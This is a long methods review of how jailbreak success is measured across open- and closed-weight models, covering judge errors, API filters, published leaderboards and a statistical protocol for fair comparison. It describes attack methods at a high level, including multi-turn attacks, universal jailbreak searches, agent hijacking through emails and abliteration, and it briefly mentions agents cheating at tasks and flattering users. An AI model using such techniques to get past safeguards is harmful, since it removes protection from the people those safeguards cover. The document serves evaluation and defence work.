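A tester who only wants to know which model is safer may not need an exact success rate. In *MJ* (July 2026), Park, Park and colleagues ran a multi-turn attack on five open-weight models, using three lists of requests, and had three trained classifiers judge the results. Under every judge, gpt-oss-20b was far more resistant than the other four models. The attack succeeded between 11% and 40% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and more than 94% of the time against each of the others.

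However, the smallest gap between gpt-oss-20b and any other model was 56 points, and only an extremely uneven judge could reverse that. The other four models were so close to 100% that their order means little, and two of them swapped places on one list when the judge changed. Across all judges and lists, the closed model GPT-4.1 mini averaged 98.45% and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 98.26%, so this pair can't show whether judges treat open and closed models alike.

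The result for gpt-oss-20b also depended heavily on the judge. The attack's success rate roughly doubled on all three lists when the judge was Qwen3Guard instead of the HarmBench classifier. Qwen3Guard may simply count more answers as harmful, but the team had also used it as the reward signal when training the attack, so the attack may have learned to produce answers that Qwen3Guard in particular flags. The team used a different classifier for its main results to reduce this risk.

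Rankings are less stable when the models' scores are closer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. Unless the reversal was due to sampling noise, either at least one judge had different error rates on the two models or the judges counted different things as success.

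### Why open and closed models may draw different errors

Developers train their models to write and refuse in different ways, and how a model is served affects what the judge receives. These differences can make some models' answers harder to judge, but public weights do not in themselves have that effect.

The evidence is strongest for refusal style. In work that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. That would make a closed model look less robust than it was. The same error can affect open-weight models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* describes Qwen3 4B as tending to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing outright, and a keyword rule would count those answers as jailbreaks.

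An answer's style can also lead a judge to miss harm. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that a trained judge missed some answers that contained harmful text but ended in a refusal, perhaps because it gave too much weight to the ending. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologises and then helps could therefore score better than one that gives the same help without apologising.

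There is less evidence on answer length. *HarmBench* reported in 2024 that measured success falls as answers get longer, but no newer test seems to have changed only the length and checked the verdicts against human labels. The *MetaBreak* result suggests this may happen because longer answers have more room for warnings at the end. Length could then affect a comparison between open and closed models if a hosted service limits the length of its answers and the self-hosted model writes longer ones. A tester can check for this by sending the judge both the full answer and a shortened version.

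Many testers also worry that a judge will favour models from its own family. *Say It Differently* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as its main judge because many of its target models were from the Qwen family, although a Qwen judge had agreed better with its human labels. It thus accepted a less accurate judge to avoid a bias it had not measured. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found self-preference in language-model judges, but this preference could raise or lower a jailbreak score. A judge might rate familiar-sounding answers as safe, or as more helpful and therefore more harmful.

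To check for family bias, a tester could have two judges from different model families score answers from both families, then compare the scores with human labels. If a Qwen judge understates harm by ten points on Qwen models and two points on GPT models, and a GPT judge shows the reverse, family bias is a plausible explanation. If both judges do worse on Qwen models, those answers are probably harder to judge.

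In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, human raters agreed especially poorly with the GPT judge on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The GPT judge had a much lower false-positive rate than the other judge compared with the humans, but it also agreed with them less, which implies it missed more harmful answers. Two newer judges, one from Alibaba's Qwen team and one from OpenAI, differed by about 30% on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. These results show that the choice of judge matters more for some models than for others, but they can't separate family bias from differences in writing style.

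*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges' accuracy on different target models. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Half the answers in the sample were harmful and half were safe. Some combinations of model and attack had only about 100 labelled answers, so chance could explain part of this 13-point difference.

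All four models in that audit had open weights. The audit excluded closed models because providers change them without notice and often suspended accounts that sent harmful requests. Testers therefore know less about judges' errors on closed models, which any open-versus-closed comparison must include.

If a hosted service's output filter resembles the judge, the score can understate how often harmful answers get through. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and no safe ones. The self-hosted model, without a filter, will score 40%. If the hosted model's filter blocks exactly the answers the judge would flag, harmful answers will still get through in 10% of attacks, but the judge will miss them all and the service will score 0%.

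A real filter and judge would overlap only partly, but testers use the same programs in both roles. OpenAI's moderation service was a filter in the ACL study and a judge in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, and researchers have used Llama Guard both ways. A tester who doesn't know what filter a service uses should have people read a sample of the answers that got through, including ones the judge labeled safe.

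## How published leaderboards and government tests handle the differences

Organisations that publish jailbreak scores handle filters, attempts and judges very differently. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, 2026, and FAR.AI announced the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues twelve days later. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for 56 models on December 1. Two days later, Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, released a leaderboard of how AI agents handle dangerous requests, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The security company Gray Swan keeps a running record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with reports on 78 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes one of the tests in HELM Safety, an older collection from Stanford.

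| Test | Models | Where open models run | Filters | System prompt | Attempts | Judge | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Open and closed | CAISI's own servers | On for closed models, none for open ones | Developer's recommendation for GLM-5.2, not stated for closed models | Best of 30 public jailbreaks | Language models | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis | Open and closed | Locally | As served for closed models, none for open ones | – | – | – | Live leaderboard |
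| Gray Swan, chemical and biological misuse | Open and closed | – | – | – | One | – | Each new release |
| Timm and colleagues | Closed | Does not apply | On | Unclear | Up to 1,500 attacks | GPT-5.4 mini, three checks | Each major release |
| 凤凰网 on Arena | Open | – | – | – | Five runs, no added attack | Language models | Closed models to follow |
| Stanford AIMS Lab on HELM Safety | Open and closed | – | – | None | Plain requests | Classifier | – |

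"Not stated" means the tester's full published report omits the detail. A dash means the setting is unconfirmed, and the tester may well describe it elsewhere.

### A filtered service against bare weights

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the results of CAISI's 2025 test of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

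The announcement doesn't say where the DeepSeek models ran or whether the American ones had their filters on. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran all the models from local weights. That can't be right for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released their weights.

Filters could in principle explain the whole gap. If the American models would also have complied with 94% of the attacks without filters, filters that caught 91% of those attacks would have brought the rate down to 8%. Llama Guard, a free public filter, did about as well on Mistral 7B in the ACL study, though against only one attack.

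One of the four American models in the evaluation was gpt-oss, which has open weights, but the announcement doesn't say whether the jailbreak test included it. If CAISI tested gpt-oss without filters, and the 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss can't have scored above 32%, even if the other three never failed. Most of the gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek would have to come from training. Training probably explains much of the overall 86-point gap, because FAR.AI's researchers later got harmful answers from the original DeepSeek-R1 on 83% of requests just by repeating them.

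The GLM-5.2 report describes its set-up in much more detail. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results, one in science and one in mathematics. Matching those results is good evidence that the model was working properly but weak evidence about its refusals, because quantization can reduce refusals without reducing quality.

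For its jailbreak test on hacking, CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests. It sent them to each model without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Language models graded whether each answer fully complied, and CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

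Choosing the jailbreak separately for each model is fairer than using the same one for all, but picking the best of 30 on so few requests inflates the score. If every jailbreak truly worked on 10% of requests, and the results were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 22% on average. CAISI avoided this problem in its test of agent hijacking (attacks hidden in an agent's emails or documents) by picking each attack on a separate development set. CAISI doesn't mention such a set in its description of the jailbreak test.

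The hijacking test also shows how much results can depend on using adaptive attacks. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task, so it gives only a rough ranking of the models.

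GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required building working software exploits. CAISI scored these tasks by counting how many messages a model completed, up to 300, before it or its filters stopped helping. This suits agents better than a yes-or-no judgement, because an agent can do a lot of harmful work before it refuses, but it doesn't measure the quality of that work. On the full set of exploit tasks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both with their outer safeguards off.

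CAISI compared the models as deployed, for a user who runs GLM-5.2 without adding any protection. This comparison can't show how much of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models comes from training and how much from filters. CAISI could have filled the missing cell in the two-by-two design by sending the same 30 requests to the unfiltered versions it used for its capability tests, though the companies may have had reasons to limit what it did with those versions.

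The report includes a fairly clean weights-only comparison, but only among open models. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all ran without added filters, so differences between them come from the models and the settings each developer recommends. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models, which is suitably cautious wording for a test that used 30 requests. These results don't apply when someone removes the model's refusals.

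Artificial Analysis made nearly the same choice about filters. It tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate how "a motivated actor" could use each model. But someone who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals, a more important advantage that the index leaves out.

Artificial Analysis also wants the index to help people choose models for their own uses, but the set-up is less suited to that. Many companies rent open-weight models from hosts that add filters. Their systems would be better defended than the one in the index, and might also reject more harmless requests.

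The index's requests cover only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leave out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This is a strength, because differences between the developers' policies should then have little effect on the scores.

The headline number combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. This stops a model from winning by refusing everything, but it also means that very different models can tie. Suppose refusals count for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average:

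| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 83.3 |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 83.3 |

Model B gives harmful help four times as often as model A. A reader interested in jailbreaks needs the refusal rate by itself, preferably from AA-Safety-Adversarial, the only part of the index that uses adversarial techniques.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which is useful but easy to misread. Suppose a service blocks 70% of harmful requests at the API, its model refuses another 25%, and the remaining 5% get a harmful answer. A bare open-weight model refuses 85%. The closed model's 25% looks much worse, but only 30% of the requests reached it, and it refused about 83% of those. The split doesn't show which model is better trained, but it does show that the service depends heavily on its filters.

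### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues compared closed services with each other and left out open-weight models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in one risk area. The five areas are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

They started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced human attacker put together 500 more. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per risk area and kept it if it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 different requests, again requiring success on at least half, and then ran those that passed on the full 72. Leaving judging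 errors aside, an attack with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the shortcut loses few good attacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

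The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large for any small difference in method to explain. The dollar figures, however, can differ by a factor of 40 for the same experiment, depending on how they are calculated. For Grok's cyber safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24, which is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates that an attacker would spend $206 to find and confirm a single jailbreak, after adjusting for near-duplicates, or $954 without the cheap first screening. The models rank in the same order under each method, so the prices are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost.

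The announcement also presents $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every risk area, but the technical report doesn't support this. In the report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical bound. If none of $N$ random attacks succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/N$ of such attacks would. The bound therefore depends on how long the team searched as well as on the model. It is the same for both robust models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't rank them. It also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to be the most effective against well-defended systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions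 a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI describes the conditions as identical, which is nearly true. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning, while Gemini and Grok ran at high. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting probably put Fable 5 and Sol, the two strongest models, at a disadvantage, though the evidence on reasoning is mixed. Output limits ranged from 8,192 tokens for Gemini to 128,000 for Fable 5 and Sol, but at the lowest limit fewer than 0.1% of answers may have been cut off.

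The attacker's access is less clear. The list of techniques includes personas written into the system prompt, but in the description of the runs, each attack is one user message, sometimes with follow-ups. Anyone repeating the test on an open-weight model would need to know whether the attacker could write to the system prompt.

The judge probably matters more than any of these settings. It was GPT-5.4 mini, which scored each answer for compliance, for relevance and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, this judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. Putting those rates into the formula for judge error gives

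$$0.764\,\alpha + 0.023\,(1-\alpha) = 0.75,$$

and so $\alpha \approx 0.98$. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%. The real bar was probably lower than that, because the judge is likely to miss mostly borderline answers, and the strongest attacks presumably produce few of those. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are likely to be too low.

Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models because the error rates are similar across them, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds.

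| Model in the labelled sample | False positives | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No successful attacks to check |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No successful attacks to check |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The miss rates for Gemini and Grok are close, but there is no miss rate for Claude or GPT. Human labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, all of which the judge had missed, but a second, blind review changed all five to failed attacks. That review covered only cases where the judge and the labeller disagreed, so it could lower the judge's measured error but couldn't reveal mistakes they shared. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both the labelled sample and the final leaderboard. Even if the judge missed a quarter of Fable 5's failures, that couldn't have hidden hundreds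 of universal jailbreaks, so the main result stands. The judge's errors would matter much more if two models had similar results.

Readers can use the leaderboard to compare closed services, as deployed, on grave risks. It includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how much usefulness each company gave up for its score.

### Biology and the effect of filters

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each API rejected a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. For the two weaker models, those figures correspond closely to the areas where random search found jailbreaks. The prices below are estimates for finding and confirming one jailbreak.

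| Risk area | Gemini: plain requests blocked | Gemini: price | Grok: plain requests blocked | Grok: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0–3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 97–100% | None found | 81–83% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3–8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology is the only area where either company blocked most of the plain requests, and also the only one with no universal jailbreak. An obvious explanation is that the filters were the main reason. Partial blocking isn't enough, since Grok's API blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests and chemistry was still the easiest area to jailbreak on Grok.

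The judge may partly explain why the team found no universal jailbreaks in biology. It missed a third of the successful biology attacks in the labelled sample, a higher share than in any other area. At that rate, even a biology jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average, below the 75% bar. But the same calculation gives 73% for explosives, which is also below the bar, and the team still found universal jailbreaks there for both models. So the judge alone is unlikely to explain why there were none in biology.

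The pattern differs for the two stronger services. Anthropic's API blocked every plain request to Fable 5 in all five areas, so these figures don't measure how well the model itself refuses. OpenAI's API blocked at most 11% of plain explosives requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the team found no universal jailbreak there either. Either the model's training or a layer that acts later, rather than blocking at the API, must have stopped those attacks.

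In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, which CAISI ran with whatever specialised classifiers their developers had set up. If Anthropic and OpenAI blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as heavily as they did for the newer models a few weeks later, filters could account for much of the gap. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports a similar pattern across a wider group of models. Open-weight and proprietary models were about equally safe overall, and open-weight models were notably worse only on biological risks. This fits the filter explanation but doesn't prove it, because weaker training in biology could produce the same result.

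### Which closed models stand for the rest

In both of its tests, CAISI took its American reference models only from OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in those companies' models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI also used. It found hundreds of jailbreaks each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which are also closed American models. Including them might have made CAISI's American group look much worse.

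NIST describes the DeepSeek test as a response to a presidential plan that directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Comparing them with the strongest American models suits that purpose. But because the 94% and 8% come from models made by DeepSeek and two well-defended American companies, they are weak evidence about open and closed models in general.

AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, has a different selection problem. According to *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons generally included one large, cutting-edge system per developer and one smaller "value" system, preferably with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Many of the open-weight models in such a list will be small, so if they get worse grades, their size could be the reason.

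### Single attempts, long conversations and repeated runs

Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using both one-message and multi-message attacks. It has results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its newest scores are low:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
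| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are all closed models. The scores are a poor guide to how well the models resist someone who keeps trying, as Gray Swan's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. They also can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of attacks that work nearly everywhere.

The tracker's 17 benchmarks cover much more than jailbreaks, including how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks and how often models flatter their users. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which appears to be about this tracker, reports in the headline that open models fare worst, but the article describes differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. A model that cheats on a coding task may still refuse to help with a weapon, so the headline doesn't show that open models are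 easier to jailbreak.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions. The latest, in November 2026, drew 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. They sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These figures count each user message as an attempt, so they are hard to compare with scores that count whole attacks. If every attack on a model succeeds but takes ten messages, the model's break rate is 10%. The rate would be 33% if only a third of attacks succeeded but each took a single message. A competition has a big advantage over a fixed list of attacks because thousands of people adapt their attacks to each target. For an open-weight model, the result still depends on which version and which filters the participants faced. The tracker's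 changelog, for example, lists a result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protections.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* measured single-message and multi-message attacks separately on 15 closed models. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were more than 54 points higher in conversations, while all three Amazon Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single messages. Models could therefore rank quite differently depending on the kind of attack. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-message rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on, so a table that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" omits a setting associated with a larger difference than most gaps between models.

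Cisco covers open-weight models in a separate report. Readers can use each report to rank the models within its own group. Comparing models across the two reports requires the same attacks, attempt limit and judge in both. It also requires knowing what filters the closed models' providers had in place.

Arena's leaderboard has the opposite gap, since it covers only open-weight models so far. According to 凤凰网, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request five times to each of 15 models, which worked as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the most compliant, complying in 44.2% of runs and with 68.3% of requests at least once. If every request had the same 44.2% chance on each run, the model would have complied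 at least once with about 95% of them, so it must refuse some requests fairly consistently.

This test uses plain requests and is a poor guide to jailbreak robustness. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second on it, complying in only 8.4% of runs, but complied with nearly every request when FAR.AI's attack controlled part of its reply.

Arena's results also show that a judge can misclassify an agent's behavior if it reads only the final message. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before eventually refusing, and such a judge would count these cases as safe. Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. Arena plans to test closed models with the same method, and will then have to decide how to handle cases where a provider's filter stops an agent halfway through a task.

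### Scores without attacks, and scores for the change under attack

HELM Safety uses plain HarmBench requests, so it measures ordinary refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that HELM also ran a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms with no system prompt, although the original tests with that set used two system-prompt settings. AIMS marks the HarmBench results as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched together and the test no longer separates models well. The leaderboard covers 81 models and is useful for finding one that answers blunt requests, but it supports none of the three jailbreak comparisons.

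Chao and colleagues tried to standardise attacks in 2024 with JailbreakBench, which put the open-weight models Vicuna and Llama 2 on the same leaderboard as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used a fixed list of 100 harmful requests and published the attack prompts so that others could rerun them. That made results much easier to check, but providers could read the prompts too, and today the leaderboard is mainly of historical interest.

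AILuminate uses artificial single prompts and no sustained conversations. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, from judging errors and from models that answer the same prompt differently each time. Its jailbreak benchmark adds attacks to this base. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a resilience gap,

$$G = N_0 - N_A,$$

where $N_0$ is the share of safe answers to plain requests and $N_A$ is the share under attack, with the same judge for both. In version 1.0, the gap was 7.57 points.

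The resilience gap isolates what the attack adds, unlike the attack success rate alone. But a very unsafe model can have a small gap. If one model falls from 99% safe answers to 80% and another from 60% to 50%, the second has the smaller gap but gives unsafe answers far more often. A false-positive rate that stays the same under attack shifts both rates about equally, so the gap is less sensitive to it than either rate alone, provided the attack doesn't change the style of the answers in a way that causes the judge to misclassify them. The gap is most informative when reported with $N_A$. It can be used for a weights-only comparison if the tester turns the filters off, or an as-deployed comparison if the tester leaves them on.

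### Tests that include altered models

None of these tests changes a model's weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes what may be the closest published benchmark to a full-access comparison. The benchmark, from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, covers the major closed and open-weight models and "abliterated" versions of open ones. In the pilot, models generally performed poorly, and the abliterated versions had almost no guardrails.

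Abliteration is meant to remove guardrails, so their absence is expected. The benchmark is more useful as a measure of operational uplift, meaning how much a model's help would add to what a terrorist could already do. This measure applies equally to a closed model that refuses, one that someone has jailbroken, and an open-weight model that never refuses. But abliteration is a cheap form of tampering. OpenAI went further by retraining gpt-oss for specific dangerous tasks, and a benchmark that stops at abliterated models could understate what a well-funded attacker would get from the same weights.

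## A protocol for a fair comparison, with a worked example

CAISI and Artificial Analysis both compared filtered services with bare open-weight models, so neither could show how much of the gap came from training. Official guidance doesn't yet explain how to make a fairer comparison. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A second guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), came from nine countries and the European Union in July, but it excludes adversarial tests of safeguards. Much of its advice still applies to those tests, and a tester can combine it with the research on jailbreak scores to get a workable protocol.

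### Planning the test

The tester should start by writing down the claim, because it determines which comparison to run. For example, the claim "Model A's training resists jailbreaks better than model B's" calls for a weights-only comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the success criterion, the range of requests and the attacker's conditions at this point. It also helps to decide the smallest gap that would matter, say five percentage points. One test can produce several gaps, and committing to one in advance prevents the tester from picking the most striking one afterwards.

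Some claims are about a limit rather than a ranking, such as "attacks succeed on fewer than 5% of requests". *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to test such claims with an imperfect judge. The method combines a small sample with both human labels and the judge's verdicts, and another sample with only the verdicts.

The tester then chooses one set of requests for all the models, spread over several risk areas. In a weights-only comparison, these should all be requests that every developer forbids. The tester develops the attacks on a separate set of requests, spends the same effort on each model, and records that effort in hours or calls. The International Network suggests exploring ideas on two to five items, tuning on a larger set, and leaving the final set untouched until the end. It describes tuning on the final set as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in tests of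 what models can do.

Before running the attacks, the tester records exactly which model and configuration they will attack. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example for a self-hosted model, since it gives the source of the weights, the hardware, the precision and the developer-recommended settings used. For an API-served model, the tester records the provider, the dated identifier and the date of every run. For both kinds of model, the tester also records the system prompt, the chat template if known, the temperature, the reasoning level and the output length limit.

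A trial run can catch mistakes with little effort. In a null test, like the one Kaplan used, the tester runs the same model twice and analyses the results as if they came from two models. If the analysis regularly finds a difference, it is flawed. Some difference is normal, though, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such statistics, notes that one model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.

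### Running the test

A full test of filters has four conditions: the open-weight model with and without a filter, and the API-served model with its filter on and off. The tester adjusts the open-weight model's filter until both filtered systems reject about the same share of harmless requests. For each attempt, the tester records whether the model refused, a filter blocked the request or the answer, or a substitute model replied. A full-access comparison also needs runs on a copy of the open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a measure of how capable that copy is.

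The tester then chooses the largest reasonable attempt budget, perhaps 100 attempts per request. If the attempts are independent, the tester can calculate the scores for smaller budgets from the same records. An attack that adapts to earlier replies needs its own run, with the score recorded at each budget. Plain requests should get as many attempts as disguised ones.

People then check the judge on a sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. In a test on biology questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared two models whose true accuracy differed by 4.8 points. One judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence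 interval that excluded zero.

A judge audit needs a fair number of labels. Timm and colleagues had 85 truly harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they could only narrow the judge's miss rate on that model to between 17% and 35%. Human labels also contain mistakes. The team changed 18 of the human labels after a blind review of 84 disputed answers, so it's worth having two people independently label at least part of the sample.

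The tester also sends harmless requests on the same topics to every system, under the same conditions but without the attacks.

### Publishing and retesting

Records need to be detailed enough for someone else to recalculate the score under different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the data logged in earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They also found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

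Full jailbreak logs contain attacks that work and answers that could help someone do harm, so a tester shouldn't post them. A reasonable compromise is to publish a table with one row per attempt, giving a code for the request, what stopped the attempt, if anything, and the judge's grade. Timm and colleagues released a redacted report to the public and offered the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

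Evaluators should retest on a fixed schedule and whenever a provider announces a new version or a filter change. Each retest needs to cover every risk area. Using expert-built attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A retest limited to biology would have shown only the improvement.

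An outsider can do most of this without anyone's permission. The table lists the parts that need the provider.

| Part of the test | What any outsider can do | What needs the provider's help |
|---|---|---|
| Filter conditions | Run the open-weight model with and without a filter, and the API-served model as sold | Run the API-served model without its filter |
| Version | Use a dated identifier and check for changes during the test | Confirm the weights, the precision and any hidden instructions |
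| Blocked attempts | Count the blocks that the service reveals | Identify blocks that look like refusals, and read the withheld answers |
| Attempt budgets | Test up to the service's limits | Get higher limits and protection from suspension |
| Judge | Audit it on every answer that gets through | Audit it on answers the filter withheld |
| Harmless requests | Run all of them | Nothing |

### Statistics for comparing models

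When both models get the same requests, the tester should analyse the difference on each request. Let $y_{A,i}$ be 1 if the attack on model A succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails, and define $y_{B,i}$ in the same way. With $d_i=y_{A,i}-y_{B,i}$ and $n$ requests, the gap is the average $\bar d$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

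The 95% margin is about ±1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it needs no extra data. Some requests are easy to jailbreak on both models and others are hard on both, and subtracting the models' results request by request removes that shared variation. If request difficulty is uncorrelated between the models, pairing doesn't help.

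Repeated attempts at the same request are not independent observations. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 200 requests, and 40% of the 2,000 attempts succeed. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives a margin of error of 2.1 points. If attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the true margin is 5.0 points. One attempt per request would have given 6.8 points, so the extra attempts helped, but much less than they would have if they were independent. Even unlimited attempts at these requests would only reduce the margin to 4.8 points, and the tester would need more requests to reduce it further.

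This mistake is probably common. Miller found that properly grouping related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Kaplan cites work by Messing in which the standard errors from typical pipelines were 40% to 60% too small. A simple remedy is to resample whole requests. The tester draws 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the attempts and disguises for each one. The tester then calculates the gap for this new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps gives the interval.

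Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make the results steadier. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly on a true/false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1. The answers no longer vary from run to run, but the variance between questions triples, and repeating the test can't reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model at a setting that attackers may not use.

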